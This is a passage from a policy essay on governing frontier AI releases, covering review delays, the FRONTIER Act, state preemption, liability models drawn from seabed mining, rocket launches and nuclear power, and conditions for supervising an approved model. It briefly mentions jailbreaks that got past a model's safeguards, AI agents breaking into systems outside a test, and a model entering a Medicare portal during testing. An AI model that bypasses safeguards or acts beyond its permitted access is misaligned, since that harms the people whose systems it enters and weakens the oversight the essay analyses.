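| Later supervision | NSA, when the model changes substantially | IVO and the Commerce Department | Evaluator and agency | The agency |

### What a delay costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into a single index of AI capability. The lead on that index has changed hands about every seven weeks (49 days). If Larkspur's model was the best in the world on March 1, a rival would typically have a better one by April 19. A 30-day review starting March 1 would leave Larkspur 19 days in the lead, and a 60-day review would end 11 days after Larkspur lost the lead.

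This assumes that the rival doesn't have to wait. If both companies' reviews take 60 days, both launch 60 days later and Larkspur keeps its 49-day lead. The serious loss comes from unequal treatment. If the NSA extends Larkspur's review to 60 days but clears the rival in 30, the lead shrinks to 19 days. An official who can extend a review therefore has considerable power over competition and should have to give written reasons for each extension.

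A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also last 45 days before a court could consider an ordinary challenge to it. That is almost as long as the typical lead on an index, which is about seven weeks. A developer would fight hard over those days, even though being first on an index isn't the same as making money and not all customers change supplier every seven weeks.

Reviews also need people. If five developers each release four models a year, and each review takes one team 30 days, the 20 reviews take 600 team-days. That is the work of 1.6 teams working every day of the year, or 3.3 teams if each review takes 60 days.

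Those are minimums, because releases don't arrive evenly. If they came at random, an agency would have more open reviews than teams on about 23% of days with two teams and 30-day reviews, and on about 24% of days with four teams and 60-day reviews. To keep such days to about one in 20 or fewer, it would need four teams for 30-day reviews and six for 60-day reviews. Real releases probably bunch together more than this, since developers like to answer a rival's launch with their own.

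If each model also had two substantial modifications that needed their own reviews, the total would rise to 60 reviews a year, which would require at least 4.9 teams if each review took 30 days, or 9.9 if each took 60. Under deemed clearance, any model whose review an overloaded agency failed to finish would be released without a full check. Congress should therefore settle the budget and the definition of "substantial" along with the deadline.

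### Political favours, incumbents and paid assessors

Sexton warns that giving the executive branch control over releases invites White House interference, and the Fable 5 suspension makes that easy to imagine. But the suspension also showed that officials can already stop a model, and LawAI, a legal research group, concludes from it that Congress urgently needs to pass a law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to notify Congress of an order within three days and publish the final version, with sensitive details removed. The Act would also be the only law federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

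It would be harder to detect the Secretary favouring a developer by not acting. After an IVO's 72-hour referral, the Secretary only has to consider an order and has no deadline to respond. The bill requires regular reports to Congress on orders issued but doesn't clearly require any on referrals that the Secretary turned down. State attorneys general could ask to receive the referrals, though they couldn't suspend the model themselves. Requiring the Secretary to explain every refusal within a week would be an easy improvement.

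Another complaint is that strict rules would protect the leading companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its own dominance. A large developer can afford an evaluator more easily than a start-up can. But the fairest answer is to exempt models that aren't dangerous, rather than companies that haven't earned much.

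The FRONTIER Act bases its requirements largely on company size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, only very large developers would have an IVO judge whether their safety practices were adequate. Other large developers would need an audit of whether they followed their own framework. A developer counts as large only if it passes both a spending test and a revenue test. A research company that had spent $15 billion on AI but had no revenue would need neither the audit nor the IVO's review, although the Secretary could still suspend its model. Anthropic's framework covers developers that pass either test, as long as their models also exceed 10²⁵ operations, which is safer. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even as training becomes more efficient.

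Sexton fears that IVOs could become rubber stamps because they depend on the companies they assess. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to disclose its funding and could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would have a defence if it had reported the weakness and recommended a good enough fix that the developer failed to make. This defence would give IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses, but it might also encourage them to include every warning they can think of.

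Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the FDA's work on new medicines, but a company that dislikes its reviewer can't choose another. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that developers could pay into a common fund. Random assignment would remove much of the evaluators' incentive to please the developers they assess. It would need enough good evaluators, and Anthropic accepts that a mature supply doesn't yet exist.

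### Licences and free speech

The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state law that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the judge must decide promptly.

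Anthropic's court option comes close to meeting those conditions. FDA-style approval would fail them, because the company has to prove its case and wait while it does so. The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable to legal challenge during the 45 days when ordinary judicial review is unavailable. In that period, Larkspur could get into court only with a constitutional claim, so its lawyers would almost certainly bring one.

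Judges might not apply the *Freedman* conditions to AI models. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, argued that publishing his code was speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion when it decided to rehear the case. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government could consider what the code does when it runs.

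Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A developer that publishes weights might still have a better free-speech claim than Larkspur, which is selling a service. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. Higher courts haven't settled whether such answers are protected.

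The Supreme Court also held in 2002 that permit rules unrelated to what people say, such as those for using a public park, don't need the *Freedman* safeguards. A review that tests whether a model can hack into a bank looks more like a rule about conduct. A review of the model's advice on making a virus is harder to defend that way, because the danger lies in the information. A review of its political opinions would probably be struck down. A review law would be more likely to survive in court if Congress named a few severe physical or financial harms, set short deadlines and guaranteed quick access to a judge.

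### Releases abroad

Larkspur couldn't avoid the FRONTIER Act by launching in London first, because the bill's definition of deployment covers foreign commerce. But once a Chinese developer with no American office publishes a model's weights, an order from Washington won't remove the copies. Gottheimer has also proposed banning Chinese open-weight models from federal government devices, but criminals could still download them.

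A long review could therefore keep Larkspur's model from people who defend banks while attackers used a foreign one. Delaying the release achieves little if the foreign model can already carry out the same attacks, but if Larkspur's model is well ahead, a delay gives banks time to repair their software before anyone else has the same ability. A reviewer should start by checking what people can already download, as Anthropic did when it ran Amazon's exploit test on eight other models.

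Shared standards would reduce the problem further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill to let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on common safety measures and tests. Agreement on how to test a model wouldn't oblige China to delay one, but it would help each government know what the other had found.

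### Whether states could go further

Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption, and technology companies have wanted it to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president can't cancel state laws by order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

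The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state rules on developing models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, considers even three years too long, and told a conference in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

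The version introduced in July is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The wording on audits also covers requirements for outside approval before release, so a state probably couldn't create its own licensing system for catastrophic risks. California's proposed power to shut down a model in an emergency doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas, so it might still be allowed.

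Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, since Larkspur can't easily train a different model for each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue and that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about faster adoption of AI. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework, and only for the specific duties the law covered.

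After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Under the new summary she released on November 19, the federal rules would become a minimum and stronger state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

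Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Trump's administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. If the bill passed, courts would have to decide which state laws counted as stronger, which may not be obvious. The July text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days, so the federal rule is stricter there. But a state might require faster reports of a narrower set of incidents, or an audit before every release with less detail in each one.

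## Fixing costs and liabilities before the activity begins

The power to refuse a release doesn't determine who pays if an approved model later causes harm. In other fields, governments have sometimes decided who would pay before an activity began. The clearest case started with a small island state that feared it could owe more money than it had.

### Nauru's question

Nauru is a Pacific island with about 12,000 people. In 2008 it sponsored a company, Nauru Ocean Resources, that wanted to explore the ocean floor for polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt. No country owns that part of the seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine it needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. The sponsor must "ensure" that the company follows the rules.

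A government that permits a mine at home generally risks only what it already has, such as its own rivers, but Nauru's *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010) pointed out that a country sponsoring seabed mining could lose more than it owns. Nauru had planned to protect itself with a private agreement that let it inspect and audit the company's work. If Nauru lacked the experts to do this, the company would hire independent officers to monitor the work on Nauru's behalf. But members of the Authority's legal and technical commission disagreed about what the Convention required of a sponsor. The company asked to postpone its application, and in March 2010 Nauru proposed putting the matter to judges.

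The Authority's council replaced Nauru's long list of questions with three more general ones and sent them to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The Chamber answered on February 1, 2011, less than nine months later and before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially.

*Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2011) explains that a sponsoring State has a duty of due diligence, which means it must do its utmost to make the company comply but doesn't have to guarantee that it will. The sponsor must pass suitable laws, enforce them and keep them up to date. The duty is stricter for riskier work, so mining requires more of a sponsor than exploration does. A sponsor also fails in its duty if it ignores a plausible danger because the science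 is incomplete.

Nauru's private agreement would not have been enough, because outsiders couldn't have used it to hold Nauru to its duties and might never have seen it. The same objection applies to the terms the US Commerce Department negotiated privately with Anthropic before it let Fable 5 return.

The company has the main liability and must pay for the actual damage. The sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage, which the claimant must prove. Suppose the company causes $900 million of damage but has only $300 million in assets and insurance. If Nauru had passed good laws and enforced them, it would owe nothing, and the other $600 million would go unpaid. If it had skipped an inspection that would have prevented the accident, it could owe the rest. If the inspection would have made no difference, Nauru would owe nothing.

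The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected some governments' argument that the sponsor should always cover the shortfall. It also found no rule in general international law that made anyone liable for it. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for damage that nobody else would pay for.

Nauru learned from the opinion how to limit its own risk, but the opinion didn't ensure that victims would be compensated. Nauru's company signed a 15-year exploration contract on July 22, 2011 (International Seabed Authority, 2026), less than six months after the judges answered.

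A government could similarly ask whether the United States owes Australia anything when an American developer's AI agents break into an Australian government system. No treaty makes the United States OpenAI's sponsor, although states are expected under general international law to take some care that activities under their control don't seriously harm other countries. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice how far that duty extends to AI. American federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions, so Congress would have to settle the question by statute.

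### Another route to the seabed

The Authority still hasn't finished its rules for commercial mining, which it began drafting in 2014. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* lists liability and compensation for environmental damage among the unresolved issues.

Nauru Ocean Resources now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In 2025 another of the firm's subsidiaries applied for American permits to explore and mine many of the same areas. The United States has never joined the Convention and has its own seabed mining law, passed in 1980. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the law's standing under international law is disputed. Nauru accepted the change, and RNZ's *Nauru could earn millions after backing US deep sea mining pathway* (2025) reports that its new agreement with The Metals Company set out the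 American route.

The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the firm's subsidiaries were breaking their contracts. Two of the subsidiaries challenged the inquiry at the tribunal, which ruled in July 2026 that it could continue as long as the Authority treated them fairly. That same month, the Authority gave Nauru Ocean Resources another five years to explore after finding that it met the criteria for renewal. The Authority's members also discussed asking the Chamber for new opinions on mining outside the treaty, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

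The American procedure has become quicker. A company can now submit one application to explore and mine, with one environmental study for both, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations*. NOAA, the US ocean agency, announced the firm's combined application in its notice *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), along with a two-hour online hearing that would give each speaker three minutes.

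NOAA must also assess whether the applicant is financially responsible, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* (2026). But the public may have trouble checking that assessment. NOAA had already certified a separate application from the firm, which covered only exploration, and conservation groups sued over that certification in September. They argue in Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA withheld relevant material, including information on whether the firm met the legal requirements.

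The Metals Company said in November that it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Even if NOAA certifies the application, it must study the environmental effects before issuing a permit.

The judges gave a clear answer, but it depended on companies and their sponsors staying within the treaty. AI developers could similarly look for a country with weaker liability rules. They would find it harder to escape rules that apply wherever they sell a model, because leaving the European or American market would cost them a lot of revenue.

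### Insuring a rocket launch

Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a rocket must pay for any damage the rocket does on the ground in another country, even if nobody was at fault. This avoids the gap the seabed judges left and gives the US government a strong reason to make private launch companies buy insurance.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much cover each launch needs by estimating its maximum probable loss. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. If a launch had a 1 in a million chance of causing $80 million of damage and a 1 in 50 million chance of causing $2 billion, the FAA would require $80 million of cover, because the $2 billion accident is too unlikely to count. For damage to government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

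The law caps the required insurance at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for government property. A company needs less if insurers won't sell that much at a reasonable price. For claims above the insured amount, the federal government can pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today, if Congress provides the money. It doesn't pay for the company's wilful misconduct, and the company is liable for anything beyond the government's share. Congress authorizes this arrangement for only a few years at a time and has renewed it repeatedly since 1988.

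A precise formula can still rely on poor figures. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA was valuing each death or injury at $3 million, as it had since 1988. The FAA would therefore put the losses from 100 casualties at $300 million, even if courts were likely to award much more.

### Sharing the cost of a nuclear accident

When American companies began planning nuclear power plants in the 1950s, insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. Together they offered $60 million of cover for each plant, which was far less than a bad accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government and capped everyone's combined liability at the total, $560 million.

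Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each large plant now has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% if necessary. With 95 reactors, the available money is:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion

Reactor owners pay their contributions only if an accident happens, and then no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. The insurance covers whoever is legally liable, including a supplier that made a faulty part, so victims don't have to work out which company's insurer to pursue.

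The law still caps liability at the total in the pool. Congress has promised to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public if the damage is greater, but it hasn't set the money aside. The Supreme Court relied partly on this promise when it upheld the cap in 1978. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American pool could provide.

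Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the industry doesn't have to insure against the worst accidents. The subsidy may be modest, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated it in 2008 at about $600,000 per reactor a year. The shared pool gives each company a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support also motivated them.

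### Calculating cover for an AI model

Suppose experts agree that the model built by Larkspur, the imaginary developer, could cause two kinds of catastrophe in a given year:

| Event | Loss | Probability in a year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to rob several banks | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Criminals use it to disable software that thousands of companies depend on | $50 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 million |

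If the law counted only events with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, Larkspur would need $1 billion of cover. If it counted events down to 1 in 100,000, Larkspur would need $50 billion, even though the larger event adds only half a million dollars to the average yearly loss. Choosing the threshold is a political decision about how unlikely a disaster must be before the law can leave it uninsured.

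The required cover is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated probability. If the real probability of the larger event were 1 in 110,000, it would fall just below the lower threshold, and the required cover would drop from $50 billion to $1 billion. Nobody could measure so small a difference in probability. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring cover in steps, or by using the average loss to set a fee and the worst plausible loss to decide how much money must be available.

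The existing systems would divide a $50 billion loss roughly as follows:

| | Launch rules | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Next layer | About $4 billion from the government, if Congress provides it | $15.8 billion from reactor owners |
| Remainder | $45.5 billion from the company, if it can pay | $33.7 billion, for which Congress has promised only to act |

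A nuclear-style pool for AI would need much larger contributions from each member. Five developers contributing $166 million each would raise only $830 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15.8 billion, which is spread across 95 reactors, each developer would have to promise almost $3.2 billion. A catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI might also reduce every member's income just as payments came due.

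### Why rocket data are better

There have been too few launches to count events that happen once in 10 million. The FAA can still estimate such a small probability because engineers can break an accident into steps they understand fairly well. Suppose one launch in 50 fails, one failure in 2,000 sends debris towards a town, and one in 100 of those debris showers hits a crowded building. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10 million chance that a launch will end with debris hitting a crowded building.

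The first figure comes from engine tests and the flight records of several thousand orbital launches since 1957, and launch failures are easy to detect. Engineers can estimate the second from the rocket's path and tests of the system that destroys it in flight, and the third from maps and the physics of falling debris. The estimates are less reliable for a new rocket, though the same physics applies.

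For Larkspur's model, the equivalent steps would be criminals getting past its filters, finding an unknown flaw in banks' software and using it before the banks could fix it. Criminals choose the weakest target and change their methods when something fails. A working jailbreak can spread to thousands of people in a day, so attacks aren't independent. Multiplying average success rates could therefore make a catastrophe look far less likely than it is.

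The record of accidents is also too short to show that such losses are rare enough. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability of a billion-dollar loss is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 model-years without one, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the probability. With 50 similar models in use at any time, that would take 60 years, or 6,000 years for the $50 billion event, and by then models like today's would no longer be in use.

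Existing records mostly leave out the financial losses that AI systems cause. OpenAI, for example, can report how often its monitor flagged an action, but not how much money the action would have cost a customer. Companies could start by reporting repair costs, lost business and the number of organisations affected after each incident. This would improve estimates of ordinary losses fairly quickly, but would help much less with estimates of rare catastrophes.

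Price-Anderson is easier to copy because it started from the coverage insurers could offer rather than the probability of an accident. A legislature could require developers to buy as much insurance as the market reasonably provides and to commit in advance to contribute more after a disaster. It could raise those contributions as the industry grew. The total would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know it before the release.

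### What insurers will cover

Many businesses already have general liability insurance, which pays out in cases such as a product injuring a customer. Policies often didn't mention AI, so a business could argue that they covered harm from it. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use new standard wording to exclude harm from generative AI. Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote these optional exclusions.

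The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

Insurers worry most that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. A company that insures 1,000 shops against fire can be fairly sure they won't all burn down on the same night. If all 1,000 use the same AI agent, one bad update could harm every shop. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not the losses from the same mistake repeated across thousands of customers.

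Developers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

A smaller market covers ordinary failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies that can pay out when a chatbot performs much worse than it did in tests. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policies. A bank that uses Larkspur's model could buy a policy like this to cover bad advice its chatbot gives customers. To price it, an insurer would want to test the chatbot and see how often the model changed. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers went further and sent their own inspectors to look for dangerous boilers. Insurers could eventually do something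 similar for AI, but an insurer that excludes catastrophic losses has little reason to pay to find their causes.

### Who can sue a developer

Most American law on harm from AI comes from old rules about negligence and faulty products. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer took too little care and that this caused the harm. Under product liability, the victim can often focus on the defect rather than the developer's conduct, but courts haven't settled when a chatbot counts as a product. In 2025, the judge in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death allowed product claims about the app's design to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the point.

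The federal hacking law lets some victims sue over break-ins, but it applies to intentional access, and a developer whose agents broke in can say that it never intended them to leave the test. A victim might still claim that the developer was negligent. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

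Two Senate bills from 2025 would move liability law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over unreasonably dangerous designs or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their systems, provided the developer publishes information about how the system works and where it fails. The rationale for the RISE Act is that a doctor can judge an AI system's advice before acting on it, which is sensible for a well-documented weakness but less so for one the doctor couldn't have found.

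The European Union has chosen wider liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A developer whose model is a component of someone else's product can also be liable if the model was the defective part.

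Victims will also find it easier to get evidence. A judge can order the company to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The judge can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be true. A developer's files on tests and safeguards, which today may be shared only with the AI Office, could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit.

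Under the directive, a company also can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from an update or a missing security fix under the company's control. Models already on the market by December 9 stay under the 1985 rules, which didn't clearly cover software, but a substantial change to a model could bring it under the new law.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A family could claim if a defective medical chatbot led to a child's death, but a bank couldn't recover stolen money, and Hugging Face couldn't have claimed for its servers. Such companies would have to rely on national laws. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some negligence claims easier, but the Commission announced in February 2025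 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

The company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence. The defence would lead to difficult arguments about AI, because a developer might know that all models of a certain kind can be jailbroken but not know which jailbreak a criminal would use.

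### Approval as a defence

If an agency approves Larkspur's model and the model then causes harm, Larkspur will probably argue that it shouldn't be liable for a product the government judged safe. American courts have accepted this argument for some medical devices and rejected it for brand-name drugs.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during a patient's heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, a process that took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements to devices approved this way. The Supreme Court held that this ban also blocked the patient's claims under state law, except where the company had broken the federal rules. The Court had earlier allowed claims over a device that went through a lighter procedure, which took an average of 20 hours.

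A year later, the Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. Although the FDA had approved the drug's label, the Court upheld her award against the manufacturer, because Congress hadn't blocked claims over drugs and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency.

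There are good arguments for giving an approved AI model some protection from liability. Reviewers consider everyone a model might help or harm, while a jury sees one badly injured person and already knows that the harm occurred. A developer that expects protection has a reason to submit to a demanding review and to give reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise see. It can also buy insurance more cheaply if its worst liabilities are capped.

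The case against protection is that a review can miss things and soon goes out of date. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite the earlier testing. If official testing had brought immunity, Anthropic would have had less financial reason to fix the problem. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that a regulator never thought to request. Under deemed clearance, a developer could gain protection because an overworked agency missed its deadline.

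In the 1990s, Michigan shielded drug companies from most claims over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. Many residents who believed a drug had injured them couldn't bring claims that people in other states could. The legislature repealed the law in 2023.

Some AI proposals have offered developers protection from liability in return for much less than a full federal review. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers certified by a private body a defence against injury claims. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers even from claims over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A published report describes a developer's precautions but doesn't show that they are good enough.

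A fairer rule would protect Larkspur from liability only for risks it disclosed and the agency examined. Suppose the agency knows that a tester got past Larkspur's filters in three of 100 attempts and approves the model anyway, with written reasons. A court could then treat the approval as strong evidence that Larkspur wasn't careless about that weakness. If a new jailbreak later worked in 80 of 100 attempts, the approval would stop protecting Larkspur once the company had learned of the problem and had time to respond. The approval would never cover risks shown by evidence that Larkspur had withheld.

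This would still leave the victims of an approved risk without compensation, as in Nauru's case. The United States addresses this problem for vaccines with a federal fund. People who believe a common childhood vaccine has injured them generally have to claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the fund.

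Claims on an AI fund would be much less regular. In the invented example, Larkspur's model would cause an average loss of $1.5 million a year. A fund that collected that amount each year would need more than 33,000 years to save $50 billion. The law would therefore have to let the fund borrow from the government after a catastrophe, and set in advance how much developers would repay.

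## Who supervises a model after review

To prevent a disaster, somebody has to watch the model while people are using it, because a compensation fund pays people only after a disaster has happened. The review should give that person the means to watch it.

A supervisor needs five things from a review: conditions that the developer must meet, access to monitoring records, prompt reports of incidents, a rule about which changes need a fresh review, and the power to suspend the model. These depend on one another. For example, an official needs prompt reports to suspend a model in time after a break-in, and can only object to what the reports show without the power to suspend it.

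The reviewer should also hand over the developer's forecasts. Comparing them with what happens is a quick way to find out whether anyone understood the model. Environmental auditors have made the same comparison for mines, dams and roads, with mixed results.

### How often impact forecasts come true

An American audit published in 1987 checked 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements. Only 30% were clearly close to what happened. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vaguely worded. The audit found relatively few wrong forecasts and even fewer unforeseen effects.

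Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, avoided the vague statements by choosing only testable numerical forecasts. Their average accuracy, meaning how close each forecast came to the actual result, was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points. The average was 33% where the damage was worse than expected and 53% for the rest. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000), relying on another scientist's summary, reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements and that some forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

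British results look better at first. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 forecasts from 28 projects. They could check 488 of these and judged 383, or 79%, to be accurate or nearly so. But they couldn't check the other 377, mostly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. They therefore confirmed only 44% of all the forecasts they started with. (The match with Buckley's figure is a coincidence.)

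These audits are decades old and used different methods, so they can't show which country forecasts best. They do suggest that an AI developer should make forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. Nobody can disprove a forecast of "low rates of misuse", but suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, predicts 20 serious alerts per million tasks and the first ten million tasks produce 600. The rate is then 60 per million, three times the forecast. The model may be misbehaving more than expected, customers may be using it differently, or the monitor may be more sensitive than it was in testing. The supervisor should find out which before more customers get access. Forecasts can be checked much sooner for an AI model than for a mine, whose supervisor might have to wait ten years for a comparable result.

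Governments often neglect this work. Bond, Alberts and colleagues (2026) found in *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* that more than 190 countries have environmental assessment laws but that follow-up is still weak. One reason is money. Ann Joyner, a Canadian planning consultant, told Canadian Consulting Engineer that most projects don't pay consultants to go back and check. The head of an Ontario professional association said that monitoring was adequate in some cases, particularly where a permit or regulation required it.

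Badly written conditions also make follow-up harder. Australia's audit office examined 43 approvals and found that 79% had at least one condition that broke the department's guidelines or contained a clerical error, according to The Canberra Times' *Regulator failing to monitor environmental laws*. Some approvals left out the requirement to tell the department when work was starting. A document released by Australia's Productivity Commission adds that a department's systems for tracking when work began were inaccurate. Inspectors who don't know that work has started can't check whether the company did what it had to do beforehand.

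Checking whether a developer met the reviewer's conditions is separate from checking whether the forecasts behind those conditions were accurate. A developer could meet every condition and still run a dangerous model if the reviewer based the conditions on a bad forecast. *Environmental auditing*, an audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, treats the two checks separately and adds a third, on whether the review procedure worked.

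### Five conditions for Larkspur's model

Suppose an agency approves Larkspur's model despite the known weakness in its filters. The agency might attach the following conditions (the numbers are illustrative).

| Condition | Who must meet it | How the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Access:** only vetted defenders of computer systems get the version with fewer filters | Head of customer checks | Picks 60 accounts at random each month and looks for proof of identity and of defensive work |
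| **Monitoring:** a person sees every serious alert within 15 minutes | Head of monitoring | Has an evaluator stage 200 harmless mock attacks without warning; at least 190 must reach a person in time |
| **Incidents:** Larkspur reports break-ins and near misses within 24 hours, including those during tests | Head of security | Compares Larkspur's internal alerts with its reports every quarter |
| **Changes:** new weights, filters or tools that could invalidate the review's findings wait for a new review | Release manager | Compares the running model and filters with the approved versions |
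| **Suspension:** Larkspur can cut off any group of customers within two hours of an order | Chief operating officer | Runs two unannounced drills a year on a small share of users |

The approval would give each person's name and a deputy's, since an order to suspend the model might arrive on a Sunday.

The first two checks rest on simple statistics. If one in 20 customers had obtained the less filtered version improperly, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A monitoring team that catches 98% of attacks would almost always pass the test with 200 mock attacks, while one that catches 90% would pass only about 1% of the time. But the attacks in the test have to resemble real ones, so the evaluator should keep inventing new mock attacks.

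The third condition covers near misses, which California's law leaves out. It also covers training and testing, when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal.

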